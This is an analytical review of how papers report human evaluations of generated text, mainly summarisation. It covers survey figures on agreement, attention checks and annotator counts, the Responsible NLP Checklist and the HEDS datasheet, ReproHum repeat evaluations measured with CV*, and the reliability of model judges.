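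*CADS* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024) reviews 133 papers on summarising English dialogue. It lists seven uses of agreement measures (two of Krippendorff's alpha, three of Cohen's kappa and two of Fleiss' kappa). That is about 5% of the papers, but many of them probably had no human evaluation. The share would be 35% if it were calculated from the 20 uses of rating scales, pairwise choice and best-worst scaling in the same table. The counts are also rough, since the text describes rating scales as the predominant method while the table shows six uses of them and nine of pairwise choice.

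Kirstein and colleagues add that published agreement was typically between 0.65 and 0.85, higher than the averages Amidei and colleagues found for text generation. Dialogue summaries may be easier to agree on, but teams also have a reason not to report poor agreement. A survey of published papers can't distinguish between these explanations because it lacks the unreported scores.

### Nobody seems to have counted attention checks

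No survey of summarisation papers appears to count attention checks, qualification tests or rules for excluding workers. The nearest figure is from Mei and colleagues, who found attention checks or similar filtering in 6% of papers on generating long texts of all kinds. The share of crowdsourced summarisation studies that used or reported attention checks is therefore unknown.

More recent reviews of summarisation have had other aims. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) set out to assess how strong the evidence is and whether the results apply in clinics. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, which also concerns medicine, looked partly for papers that introduced new evaluation methods. Such papers would be a poor guide to how carefully people report a routine evaluation.

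Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues counted 110 summarisation papers at the main conferences and one leading journal in 2020, and 278 in 2025. The three surveys in the table cover no papers published after 2022, so they miss most of this growth and the period in which language models took over much of the evaluation. The surveys' figures may no longer describe current papers.

A coder could fill part of the gap by going back to the 49 crowdsourced studies already identified in Steen and Markert's spreadsheet and adding a column for attention checks. The coder would have to read the appendices too, and should record "no attention checks" separately from "not mentioned". Writing to the researchers would help show how many used checks without reporting them, although some would no longer remember.

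### Why the total number of annotators matters

Suppose a paper reports that annotators judged summaries of 100 articles, that three of them scored each summary, and that system A beat system B by 0.40 points. The total number of annotators is missing. A reader who wants to know how far to trust the gap has to allow for annotators' preferences between the systems, and the effect of these depends on how many people took part. With the same invented amounts of variation as in the earlier power calculations, and an equal division of the work, the possibilities include:

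| Total annotators | Articles per annotator | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.00 to 0.80 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.12 to 0.68 |
| 60 | 5 | 0.17 to 0.63 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.18 to 0.62 |

With 60 annotators, A is very probably better, but with three, the result is compatible with no difference. An exact interval for three would be even wider, because three people are too few to show how much annotators vary. The published description fits every row, so the reader can't resolve this by recalculating. A significant t-test in the paper doesn't resolve it either, because the test is unreliable with so few annotators and the reader can't rule out that there were only three.

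The number of judgements per summary is a poor substitute for the total number of workers. In one experiment by Iskender and colleagues, 86 crowd workers took part, and three scored each of 256 summaries. Another had only 46 workers, but 24 scored each of 50 summaries. Iskender and colleagues published the number of workers in each experiment, so readers can also work out that a worker scored about nine summaries on average in the first and about 26 in the second.

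That average workload is useful to know because someone who scores 26 summaries has time to get used to the scale, but may also get tired or careless. The total number of workers also affects the cost of repeating a study, since each new worker needs instructions and perhaps a qualification test. If a team repeating the study knows only the number of judgements per summary, it might recruit three people where the first team recruited 300. It then could not tell whether a different result came from the systems or from the smaller group.

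Even the total isn't enough if some annotators did far more than others, which is why Steen and Markert asked for the full design.

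## Reporting across text generation research, and the effect of checklists

The reporting gaps in summarisation papers also appear in research on other kinds of generated text. Surveys of this wider literature provide the closest available figures to a reporting rate for attention checks. They also give some evidence on whether reporting has improved since 2018 and whether checklists for authors contributed to any improvement.

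### The record up to 2021

*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviews the 165 papers with a human evaluation from the International Natural Language Generation Conference (INLG) and its European counterpart between 2000 and 2019. It counts each quality judged as a separate evaluation, for a total of 478. The papers did not give the question annotators were asked in 311 of these (65%), define the quality in 279 (58%) or even name it in 98 (21%). They used "fluency" to mean 15 different things. When the researchers tested their coding on other papers, they often disagreed about what a study had measured, with an alpha of only 0.12 to 0.25.

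Van der Lee and colleagues surveyed 304 papers in *Human evaluation of automatically generated text* (2021) and found that 19% reported agreement between judges. In 39% of the papers, between one and five judges rated the texts. Karpinska and colleagues compared crowd workers with teachers and also surveyed 45 papers that had used Mechanical Turk, most of which omitted crucial details of the task. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* covers 66 papers from 2021, 48 of which included a human evaluation. Of these 48, 28 described the annotators, 12 included a significance test, one released the judgements and none included a power analysis.

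### What 284 recent papers report

Mei and colleagues started with 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025. They used keywords and a vote among three language models to pick out 1,891 papers in which people seemed to have judged medium-length or long generated texts. They sampled 356 of these, found that 72 did not belong, and coded the other 284 by hand. All 284 are from 2024 or 2025, and 26 are about summarisation.

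The form had 37 questions, 20 of them about details that readers need to interpret or repeat a study. Coders gave credit for any information about a detail, however vague, and looked only at the first human evaluation in each paper. The median was still only 7 of the 20 details, and no paper had all of them. Mei and colleagues had expected most studies to report 15 or 16, since some details don't apply to every study. The results include:

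- 216 papers (77%) gave the number of annotators.
- 146 (52%) gave the annotators' guidelines.
- 130 (46%) gave a value for agreement.
- 99 (35%) named a recruitment platform, which leaves 65% that named none.
- 81 (29%) mentioned pay.
- 61 (22%) described a procedure for ensuring quality, such as training or a pilot study.
- 16 (6%) described filtering the data afterwards, for instance with attention checks.
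- None used a power analysis.

These counts follow from the published percentages, which fit a total of 282 papers better than 284.

Of the papers known to have had more than one annotator, 51% reported agreement. That is at most about 110 papers, so around 20 others must have reported agreement without giving a usable number of annotators. Among papers that gave the number, the median was three annotators, few enough for personal preferences to produce false differences between systems.

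### Why 6% is not the rate for crowdsourced studies

Many of the 284 papers did not use crowd workers. About 200 gave some information about their annotators' background. Of these, half used domain experts, 31% used students and 13% used the paper's own authors, with some papers using more than one group. Researchers have little reason to include attention checks, such as a line telling annotators to select "2", when the annotators are a couple of colleagues.

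The published figures aren't enough to calculate the rate for crowdsourced studies alone. If all 16 papers with filtering were among the 99 that named a platform, their rate would be 16%. But not everyone on such platforms is an anonymous crowd worker (Upwork, for example, also supplies professional freelancers), and some papers that named no platform may have used crowd workers too.

The question behind the 6% figure also covered filtering other than attention checks, such as removing outliers. Mei and colleagues write in the heading for this result that quality control is "rarely employed", but their coders could record only whether a paper mentioned it.

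### How far the coders agreed

Mei and colleagues tested their coding on five papers. They compared the answers of three trained contributors, who were students, with answers that the two lead researchers had agreed on. The paper gives two different sets of results:

| Type of question | Methods section | Model paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 81% agreement, kappa 0.51 | 73% agreement, kappa 0.54 |
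| Multiple choice | 53% to 69% agreement, kappa 0.46 to 0.52 | kappa 0.25 to 0.30 |

The second column comes from the researchers' template paragraph for reporting a human evaluation. The 73% may come from an earlier sentence about the agreement all collaborators reached after training. That would explain one of the mismatches but not the lower kappas. The template also describes kappas of 0.25 to 0.30 as "moderate", although they are only "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale.

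Neither set shows how well the coders recognised attention checks. If 6% of papers describe filtering, there is about a 75% chance that none of five randomly chosen papers does, so the coders could have agreed perfectly on that question by answering "no" every time. One lead researcher also rechecked 105 papers that others had coded, which is a better safeguard, but the paper does not report how many mistakes this found.

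Mei and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, for the papers they could not read themselves. It matched the human coders on data filtering in 90% of 125 test papers, fewer than the roughly 94% that a program always answering "no" would have matched. The model's answers suggest that reporting hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, but they are weak evidence for rare details such as filtering.

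### Evaluations of hallucination

A hallucination is a statement in a generated text that is false or has no basis in the source. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024, 31 of which concerned summaries. The researchers searched 12,418 papers for relevant terms and read the 150 that used them most prominently. They therefore selected papers in which human evaluation was important, which probably describe it better than most papers do.

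According to the text, 22 of the 64 evaluations (34%) stated a quality assurance method, while the charts imply 23. The most common method was a pilot study, used in seven evaluations. The chart of methods has no category for attention checks, but it lists three studies under "other". Only about 14 of the 64 evaluations used crowd workers, so the 34% is not a rate for crowdsourced studies.

The counts for agreement differ more. According to the text, 27 evaluations reported none, but a chart puts the number at 20. Agreement in the other evaluations is described in the text as high in 20, medium in 15 and low in 2, which makes 37 and is consistent with the figure of 27. The chart's label refers to agreement metrics, so the chart may count seven more evaluations as reporting agreement because they named a coefficient, even though they gave no usable result. On the stricter count, 37 of 64 evaluations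 (58%) reported how well their annotators agreed.

Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that few of the reported agreement scores were low because researchers with poor agreement may not have reported it. They also found that reported details can be of little use. Papers provided guidelines for 46 of the evaluations, but only six included examples, which annotators need to tell a hallucination from a loose paraphrase.

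### Reporting from 2018 to 2025

*Who Annotates in NLP?* covers eight years of natural language processing (NLP) research. It counts annotation tasks, each of which is one set of instructions applied to one set of data. Some tasks produced datasets and others judged model output. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "human evaluation" and "crowdworker", and ended up with 1,603 papers containing 2,667 tasks.

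A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the papers and filled in a form with 26 categories for each task. To test it, at least two people coded each of 72 tasks from 41 other papers and then settled their disagreements. The model matched the settled answers in 79.9% of cases, with an average alpha of 0.61. Before the discussions, the human coders matched each other in 79.2% of cases, with an alpha of 0.59. This comparison slightly favours the model because settled answers contain fewer mistakes than one person's first attempt. The model matched the first attempts in 74.8% of cases.

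The results show clear improvement in most details, but not all:

| Share of tasks reporting | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable guidelines | 20% | 40% |
| Pay, or that the work was unpaid | 37% | 63% |
| Total number of annotators | 49% | 68% |
| Training of annotators | 13% | 21% |
| A measure of agreement | 34% | 42% |
| Number of annotators per item | 69% | 63% |
| Filtering after collection | 28% | 24% |

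The published table implies higher rates for agreement (44% and 52%) because it divides by the number of coefficients recorded instead of the number of tasks, so a paper with three coefficients counts three times.

Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that reporting has not improved since the survey by Howcroft and colleagues, but they compared their results with those of a survey that had asked different questions. The table is better evidence on this point because it uses the same form for every year. However, its figures are probably too high for human evaluations of generated text, because the keyword search favoured papers that mentioned human annotators in the title or abstract. Also, only about half of the tasks involved judging model output, and papers consistently described those in less detail than tasks that produced datasets.

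Reporting rates also depend on definitions. *Who Annotates in NLP?* found recruitment information for 90% of tasks, counting any description of who the annotators were, such as "two students". Mei and colleagues found that only 35% of papers named the platform where researchers found their annotators.

### Filtering in crowdsourced tasks

*Who Annotates in NLP?* also found that papers reported filtering or checking the answers afterwards in 72% of crowdsourced tasks on subjective and social language, such as hate speech, and in 62.5% of other crowdsourced tasks. These are the closest available figures for how often crowdsourced studies report attention checks, and they are about ten times the 6% that Mei and colleagues found.

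The two results are consistent. The survey contains 834 crowdsourced tasks, and if 62.5% to 72% of them had filtering, that makes 521 to 600 tasks. In total, 669 of the 2,667 tasks had filtering, which leaves 69 to 148 among the 1,833 that did not rely on crowd workers alone, or 4% to 8%. The 6% therefore looks like a typical rate for studies with students, experts and authors as annotators.

The higher figures don't measure how often crowdsourced evaluations of text report attention checks. The category includes removing bad items and disqualifying annotators for other reasons. It was also one of the hardest to code. The human coders had an alpha of 0.19 before they discussed their answers, although the model later reached 0.60 against their settled answers. The figures also cover dataset building, which is better documented. The reporting rate for attention checks in crowdsourced evaluations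 of text is probably well above 6%, but it could be well below 62.5%.

The fall in reported filtering from 28% to 24% of tasks probably reflects a shift away from crowdsourcing rather than less care with crowd workers. Crowdsourced tasks fell from 47% of the total to 25%. If the reporting rates for crowdsourced and other tasks had stayed the same, this shift alone would have lowered the overall rate by about 12 percentage points or more. The overall rate fell by only four points, so reporting probably improved in at least one of the two groups.

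Reports of screening crowd workers, for instance by approval rate, show a similar pattern. The share of all tasks with reported screening fell from 24% to 18%, but the share of crowdsourced tasks rose from about half to between 59% and 72%. The range is wide because some screened workers may have belonged to mixed groups of annotators.

### The checklist and the datasheet

Two forms are meant to improve reporting. One, the Responsible NLP Checklist, is a set of questions that authors answer when they submit a paper. It has been part of ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main computational linguistics conferences, since the 2022 NAACL conference. In Section D, on human annotators, question D1 asks for the full text of the instructions given to them, including screenshots, and D2 asks how the researchers recruited and paid them. Neither asks about agreement or attention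 checks.

The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) is a more detailed form for describing a single human evaluation. Howcroft and colleagues called for something similar in their 2020 survey. They published a short list of minimum details to report and planned to expand it into a full checklist. Anya Belz, who took part in the survey, then developed HEDS with Anastasia Shimorina. Belz and Craig Thomson published version 3.0 in 2025.

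Researchers rarely use the datasheet. Only one paper in the hallucination survey included a completed copy, so the survey can't show whether the datasheet improves reporting. A comparison would be difficult even with more examples, because people who volunteer to fill in a long form probably care about documentation anyway.

### Whether the checklist helped

In the hallucination survey, 47 papers came from venues that used the checklist. Schmidtová and colleagues counted how many of them lacked the details that D1 and D2 ask for. Subtracting these counts from the survey's totals gives the figures for the other 17, assuming that the 47 and the 64 count the same units:

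| Missing detail | Under the checklist (47) | Others (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 14 (30%) | 4 (24%) |
| User interface | 30 (64%) | 4 (24%) |
| Who the annotators were | 13 (28%) | 1 (6%) |
| Pay | 31 (66%) | 6 (35%) |

The papers under the checklist reported each detail less often than the others. This doesn't mean the checklist made reporting worse, because eight of the other 17 evaluations came from INLG, a specialist conference outside the checklist system, whose authors probably know more about human evaluation than most. But the first column alone shows that many authors left out details the checklist explicitly asks for. Of the papers that Mei and colleagues coded, which appeared two or three years after the checklist was introduced, 48% had no guidelines and 71% had no information on pay.

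*Who Annotates in NLP?* tests the checklist's effect over time. Each task gets a score, which is the share of the applicable details that the paper reports. A study that reports 6 of 15 applicable details scores 0.40. The researchers then fitted an interrupted time series, a model that allows the trend to change at a known date:

score = *a* + *b* × year + *c* × after + *d* × (year × after)

The variable "after" is 0 through 2021 and 1 from 2022. Years are counted from 2022, so *c* is the jump in that year and *d* is the change in the yearly rate of improvement. A checklist that worked at once would produce a large *c*, and one that worked gradually would produce a positive *d*.

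Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, moved up slightly in 2022 and then rose more slowly than before. The researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate gain. They considered whether the growth of model evaluations, which papers describe poorly, had pulled the average down and hidden a benefit. But the scores for dataset tasks levelled off at about the same time, so this can't be the whole explanation.

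The checklist may still have had an effect. A line through four years of scores is a weak basis for predicting the next four, and reporting may have been about to level off anyway. The checklist also drew on one that NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had introduced in 2021, so some authors may have changed their habits before 2022. The researchers suggest the checklist may have made reporting more uniform, because the scores of the ACL, EMNLP and NAACL conferences are now closer together. However, ACL and NAACL had already been catching up with EMNLP before 2022.

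Changes in individual details are also ambiguous. If the checklist worked, reporting should have improved most for the details it asks for. Reporting of guidelines rose by 20 percentage points and of pay by 26. Among the details that D1 and D2 do not mention, reporting of the number of annotators per item and of filtering fell, but reporting of the total number of annotators rose by 19 points. A better test would use the same form to code papers published at INLG and at the checklist conferences before and after 2022. If reporting improved equally in both groups, the checklist would explain little of the improvement.

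### The case against longer forms

The first objection to longer forms is that they take time and space to fill in. Mei and colleagues accept that researchers who test a new version of a model every few days may reasonably put speed first. Schmidtová and colleagues recommend the datasheet but admit that it can seem overwhelming, and suggest that the checklist may need to be simplified. They say authors should at least read the datasheet to learn what to report.

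Mei and colleagues reply that the essentials fit into one paragraph. Their template of about 160 words covers the coders, their training, the sample and the agreement, with the guidelines in an appendix. It is short enough for any paper, but its agreement figures are mismatched, so authors also need to check such a paragraph against their results.

When a paper leaves details out, readers who need them have to spend time looking for them. Howcroft and colleagues had designed their own form and practised with it, but still needed 25 to 30 minutes to find and code the information in one paper. If ten readers each spent 25 minutes searching, they would lose more than four hours in total. The researcher who ran the study could report the details without searching, provided she recorded them at the time.

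Software could reduce the work of reporting. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a standard report for evaluations of general-purpose AI models and argue that such reports should be easy to write. They recommend annotated templates, completed examples, and programs that draft answers from technical documents for authors to check. Their format is mainly for benchmark scores, but the same methods would suit a datasheet. For example, a program could copy the number of workers from the platform's records, though it could not supply the wording of an attention check if nobody had saved it.

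The second objection is that authors complete the forms themselves and, according to Mei and colleagues, reviewers rarely audit them. Adding questions may therefore just produce more careless answers. A complete answer can also describe a poor procedure. Schmidtová and colleagues cite a study by Ruan and colleagues in which only 30% of text generation papers released their guidelines, and 77% of those guidelines had flaws.

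Schmidtová and colleagues therefore ask for stricter reviewing. A conference could automate part of it by using a model to list the details that seem to be missing from a paper, then asking the authors to add them. Running Gemini on the papers in *Who Annotates in NLP?* cost €8,300, or about €5 for each of the 1,603 papers in the final survey. Gemini differed from the settled human answers in a fifth of cases, so a person would have to confirm the gaps before anyone rejected a paper over them.

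Adding questions to a checklist can also do harm. *Who Annotates in NLP?* recommends reporting annotators' age, gender and political orientation when the task is subjective, but warns against pressing researchers to collect sensitive personal data that they do not need. If reviewers reject papers with low agreement, requiring authors to report agreement puts those who do so honestly at a disadvantage and gives others a reason to remove annotators who lower it before calculating the figure. Schmidtová and colleagues urge reviewers not to reject a paper for low agreement if its authors took proper care over quality and discuss the result.

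## Repeating published evaluations, and what missing details do to comparisons

A full description of a human evaluation lets another team repeat it with new annotators and check whether the systems rank in the same order. Anya Belz, who developed the HEDS datasheet, and Craig Thomson have organised most such attempts through ReproHum, a project with partner labs in universities and companies. They soon found that most published evaluations omit too many details to be repeated.

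### How few evaluations another team can repeat

In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) searched papers from the main ACL conference and the journal TACL between 2018 and 2022 for the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants", and found 177. They dropped 61, mostly because they had no new human evaluation, and a few because a repeat would have cost over $2,000 or needed specialists such as doctors. Summarisation was the most common task among the remaining 116 papers, with 33.

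Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers gave enough public information to repeat their evaluations, so the researchers emailed an author of each paper to ask for the texts that annotators had seen, the interface, the number and type of annotators, and the cost. They received replies about 45 papers (39%) and enough information to continue with 20 of those. After several more rounds of questions, the basic facts were clear for 15 of the 116 papers (13%). When authors replied but could not help, the most common reason was that they had left their position, usually as graduate students, and nobody had kept the files.

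Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, checked the 5% estimate on 20 papers drawn at random from a larger set, using only public material. One of the 20 supplied both the texts and the interface, which matches the estimate, though with so few papers the true share could be as high as 25%. The papers contained 26 experiments. The total number of annotators was clear in 14 of these and the number per item in 19, but only 3 made clear whether annotators had received any instructions beyond the basics.

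### Errors that came to light in the files

From the usable experiments, the researchers chose six that differed in the number of annotators, their training and the difficulty of the task. While preparing the repeats, they found problems in five of the six. They list these without naming the papers:

- Published scores were wrong, which made systems look better or worse than they were.
- The number of items in the paper did not match the files.
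- The original team had meant to show items in random order but applied the randomisation wrongly.
- The paper reported equal workloads, while the files showed very unequal ones.
- Some workers, but not others, faced improvised attention checks. Those who failed could not continue, but the team kept the work they had already done. It could no longer explain what the checks had been.
- The team combined judgements by picking a preferred annotator instead of averaging.

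Readers could hardly have discovered these problems from the papers. The surveys of reporting rates would count wrong scores, item counts and workloads as "reported", so their rates overstate how much correct information papers contain. Six experiments are too few to estimate how common such errors are, and they came from researchers willing to share their files.

Dhar and colleagues mention preregistration (publishing the plan before collecting data) and piloting, two remedies that Thomson, Reiter and Belz proposed in a 2024 paper on common flaws. A preregistered plan would have made it harder to pick a preferred annotator afterwards, and a pilot could have exposed the faulty randomisation.

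### Measuring how close a repeat comes

A repeat can produce different scores but the same ranking, so one number is not enough to describe it. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, sets out separate measures for different types of result. For single scores, such as one system's average, the measure is a coefficient of variation, which expresses the spread of the scores as a percentage of their mean:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4*n*)) × *s*\* / |*m*|

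Here *n* is the number of scores (the original and its repeats), *m* is their mean, and *s*\* is their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. The factor in brackets, which also appears in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021), makes a further correction because the spread calculated from two or three scores tends to be too low. Researchers in other fields have also adopted the formula. For example, *RecourseBench* (2026) applies it to methods that tell people how to change an automated decision about them.

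Yao and colleagues' system writes questions and answers about children's stories. Its average readability was 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 5, but 3.85 in a repeat evaluation. Since the scale starts at 1, the calculation subtracts 1 from each score, leaving 3.71 and 2.85, which have a mean of 3.28. With *s*\* at 0.762, CV* is 100 × 1.125 × 0.762/3.28 = 26.1. When there are only two scores, CV* is almost exactly the difference between them as a percentage of that mean (0.86/3.28 = 26.2%).

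Belz and Thomson call CV* values up to about 10 good, values up to about 30 medium and anything higher poor. They based these bands on the repeats they had collected, not on how much error is acceptable in a comparison. CV* depends on where the scores fall on the scale. On a five-point scale, a drop of 0.4 points gives a CV* of 12 if the first score is 4.4, and 66 if it is 1.8.

For a set of scores, Spearman's correlation compares only their order, while Pearson's compares the scores themselves. The correlation between the two runs of *QAScore* is an example. Stated findings need a different measure, and the ReproHum team uses the share of pairs of systems that keep their order. This is a weak test when there are few systems, because two random orderings agree completely one time in six with three systems and half of the time with two.

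### Results up to 2025

Belz and colleagues reviewed repeat evaluations from before 2023. The ranking of systems matched the original for only 3 of 13 qualities, and no study reproduced the ranking for every quality it measured.

Labs have since reported their repeats at a yearly event called ReproNLP. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition as probably the last. It lists 26 sets of results for 2023 to 2025, each for one quality in one original study. By the bands above, 8 are good, 13 medium and 5 poor, although values from two runs are not strictly comparable with values from three.

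Repeat evaluations reproduced the original rankings moderately well. The overviews for 2024 and 2025 cover 22 repeats by ReproHum labs, 11 of which kept every pair of systems in the original order. Across all 22, 116 of 154 pairs (75%) kept their order, compared with about half expected from random orderings. Some pairs were easy to order because they compared a human text with a machine's.

Studies with more annotators tended to give more repeatable results. With seven or more, CV* stayed below 23 in 13 of 14 cases. The two worst results came from tasks in which annotators counted things, such as repetitions. In one, two people had originally found no repetitions in a system's output, and two others found 13. That difference gives nearly the highest CV* that two scores can have. The correlation between the two sets of counts was still 0.99, because both pairs of annotators found by far the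 most repetitions in the same two systems.

Comparing texts gave an average CV* of 16.35, against 23.06 for rating them one at a time. Part of this advantage comes from how the comparison scores are calculated. A strict group of annotators can lower every system's score when it rates texts one at a time, but not when it picks the best and worst of several, because those scores always average zero across systems.

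### Three summarisation evaluations

Bai and colleagues (2021) evaluated summaries written in a different language from the source. Seven annotators picked the most and least informative of four summaries, one of them a human reference. A system's score was the share of times it was picked as best minus the share of times it was picked as worst. The reference scored 0.26 originally and 0.25 in the repeat. The three systems scored 0.06, −0.13 and −0.18 originally and 0.08, −0.13 and −0.19 in the repeat. The mean CV* was 1.08, the lowest for any human evaluation in the series. The ranking stayed the same, even for the two weakest systems, whose scores were the closest.

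The second case is harder to judge. Gu and colleagues (2022) compared two systems for summarising long documents, MemSum and NeuSum. Annotators ranked the better summary 1 and the other 2, or both 1 if they were identical. MemSum's average rank was 1.38 and NeuSum's was 1.57. Repeating the evaluation, a lab in Dublin also put MemSum ahead, by 1.27 to 1.33, but a lab in Bielefeld put NeuSum ahead, by 1.46 to 1.49. A difference of 0.03 is practically a tie, so the Bielefeld result weakens the original claim more than it contradicts it.

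The Dublin annotators also seem to have declared far more ties, for about 40% of the pairs compared with 5% in the other two runs. Without ties, the two average ranks would add up to 3, but they add up to 2.60 in Dublin and to 2.95 in the original and in Bielefeld. The Dublin annotators may have understood the rule about identical summaries differently. As a result, the Dublin scores are further from the original ones than the Bielefeld scores are (a CV* of 43 against 23), even though Dublin agreed on the winner.

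Feng and colleagues (2021) had four annotators rate how informative summaries of long meetings were, from 1 to 5. There were ten summaries from each of seven sources: human writers, a system called HMNet, a system called PGN, and four variants of PGN. Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report repeats by labs in Prague and Bielefeld, each again with four annotators:

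| Average informativeness | Original | Prague | Bielefeld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries | 4.70 | 4.60 | 2.40 |
| HMNet | 3.52 | 2.68 | 2.20 |
| PGN (DALL) | 3.33 | 1.85 | 2.52 |
| PGN (DKE) | 3.20 | 1.93 | 2.18 |
| PGN (DRD) | 3.15 | 1.90 | 3.00 |
| PGN (DTS) | 3.05 | 1.85 | 2.27 |
| PGN | 2.92 | 1.53 | 2.18 |

In Prague, every system scored at least 0.8 points lower than before, but 18 of 21 pairs kept their order. The correlation with the original scores was 0.99, partly because the human summaries scored high. Without them, it falls to 0.88.

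The Bielefeld repeat reproduced neither the scores nor the ranking. The human summaries scored 2.3 points lower than in the original and ranked below two variants of PGN, and the correlation with the original was 0.01. Belz and Thomson note that the repeat still confirmed about half of the findings (12 of 21), but random scores would confirm about as many. The variants' advantage over plain PGN was fairly stable. All four beat it in the original and in Prague, and in Bielefeld three beat it and the fourth tied.

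An evaluation of machine-written scientific definitions by August and colleagues (2022) also failed on both counts. Two annotators judged whether each definition contained an error. In the original, both found an error in 16% of one system's definitions and 67% of another's. In the repeat, they did so for 57% and 54%, so the system that had been far more accurate now looked slightly worse.

### Comparing two papers

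Suppose two papers use a five-point scale to rate coherence. One reports a mean of 4.1 for system A and 3.7 for its baseline, the simpler system used for comparison. The other reports 3.9 for system B and 3.2 for its own baseline. Is A more coherent than B?

The evaluation by Yao and colleagues shows how far such scores can move when the texts stay the same. Labs in Bucharest and Twente both repeated the readability ratings:

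| Average readability | Original | Bucharest | Twente |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written questions and answers | 4.95 | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| Yao and colleagues' system | 4.71 | 4.52 | 3.85 |
| Baseline | 4.08 | 4.17 | 3.14 |
| System's lead over the baseline | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

The order was the same all three times. But a reader who compared the baseline's score from Bucharest (4.17) with the system's score from Twente (3.85) would conclude that the baseline was better. The difference of 0.2 between A and B is smaller than that error, so it does not show which of them is more coherent.

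Comparing each system's lead over the baseline (0.4 for A and 0.7 for B) instead of its score removes differences in overall strictness. But both papers would need to use the same baseline on the same articles, and even then the comparison would be unreliable. In the table, the same system's lead doubles from one lab to another. Random answers also shrink a lead, so a system would look less impressive in the paper with more careless workers.

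Missing details do the least harm to comparisons within a single paper, such as the one between system A and its baseline. If the same annotators judged both systems, their strictness, their reading of the instructions and the exclusion rule affected both, though not always equally. A quarter of such orderings changed in the ReproHum repeats, so a small lead from a few annotators still deserves little trust.

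| Missing detail | What readers can't conclude |
|---|---|
| Exclusion rule | Whether scores or leads from two papers differ because of the systems or because of the share of careless answers |
| Annotator pool | Whether one group was stricter, and which readers the result applies to |
| Instructions | Whether two papers that report "coherence" measured the same quality |
| Total number of annotators | Whether a lead inside one paper reflects more than a few people's taste |
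| Who judged which system | Whether a lead inside one paper reflects a stricter group for one of the systems |

An exclusion rule alone can change a score by more than the difference between A and B, as it did when Karpinska and colleagues removed workers who had rushed. The choice of annotators can matter even more. In the same study, crowd workers rated the relevance of GPT-2's stories 0.9 points higher than teachers did.

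Readers need the instructions because the name of a quality can mislead. Yao and colleagues' annotators rated "readability", which the form explained as "grammarly correct and clear language". Belz and Thomson point out that this definition mixes readability, grammar and clarity. A reader would have to know that to compare the scores with another paper's readability scores.

For comparisons within a paper, the most important missing detail is the total number of annotators. The earlier intervals showed that a lead of 0.40 may be consistent with no difference if only three people judged everything.

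No statistical correction can replace these details. A researcher who needs to know whether A is more coherent than B should have one group of annotators judge both systems' summaries of the same articles, in random order. This requires both teams to have published their summaries or systems.

### Metrics and model judges tested on such data

Researchers usually test an automatic metric by correlating its scores with human ones, so an unreliable human evaluation makes the test unreliable too. If a metric's scores for Feng and colleagues' seven sources equalled the original human averages, its correlation with human judgement would be 1 on the original data, 0.99 on the Prague data and 0.01 on the Bielefeld data.

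New labels can also change the scores of programs tested on them. Belz and Thomson describe a repeat in which new annotators labelled the sentiment of Malayalam comments, and the number of comments labelled "mixed feelings" rose from 70 to 144. Rebuilding the simpler of two classifiers changed its scores by a mean CV* of 7.65, whereas training and testing it on the new labels changed them by 47.70. The better classifier still came first, so here too the ranking was more stable than the scores.

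Many researchers don't compare automatic metrics with their own human ratings. For *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) read 110 papers from 2023. In 53 of them, researchers used both automatic metrics and human evaluation, but only a minority examined how the two were related. Across all 110 papers, researchers gave no reason for 77% of their uses of metrics and justified only five uses by a correlation with human judgements.

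Model judges raise the same problem, and pooling human ratings can also make them seem better than humans when they are not. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that model judges often appear to match or surpass humans when researchers compare them with a pooled human label, such as an average. Suppose single human ratings correlate with each other at 0.30. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three has a reliability of 0.56. A model as reliable as one person would then correlate with that average at √(0.30 × 0.56) = 0.41 and seem better than the humans at 0.30. A fair test would also compare single humans with a pooled label.

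Belz and colleagues have also used models to decide between an original evaluation and its repeat when the two conflict. For August and colleagues' definitions, the models' results correlated at 0.98 with the original and at −0.16 with the repeat, which suggests that the repeat was the outlier. For an evaluation of rewritten sentences, the models' results matched the original on 10 of 15 pairs and the repeat on 9, a difference too small to favor either. The method is useful as a hint, but it is partly circular, because researchers trust model judges on the basis of their agreement with human evaluations like these.

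The choice of model judge also affects the results. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared model judges with human votes on nine systems. Kendall's tau between a judge's ranking and the human one ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Conclusions were more often right when a judge from a second company confirmed them, but only because this step removed the mistakes of one poor judge. Papers that use different model judges are therefore no easier to compare than papers that use different crowds.

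### Whether changed worker pools explain the failures

A repeat can fail even if the original paper was well reported, because crowds change over time and new workers may have different tastes. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser (2024), in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce a 2021 fluency comparison by Liu and colleagues, and they mention that they had no access to the original participants. A second lab repeated the same comparison, and the two repeats correlated at 0.75 with each other but at −0.36 and 0.07 with the original. A change in the crowd would explain this pattern, but so would an undocumented detail, because ReproHum labs that repeat the same study agree on how to fill any gaps in its description.

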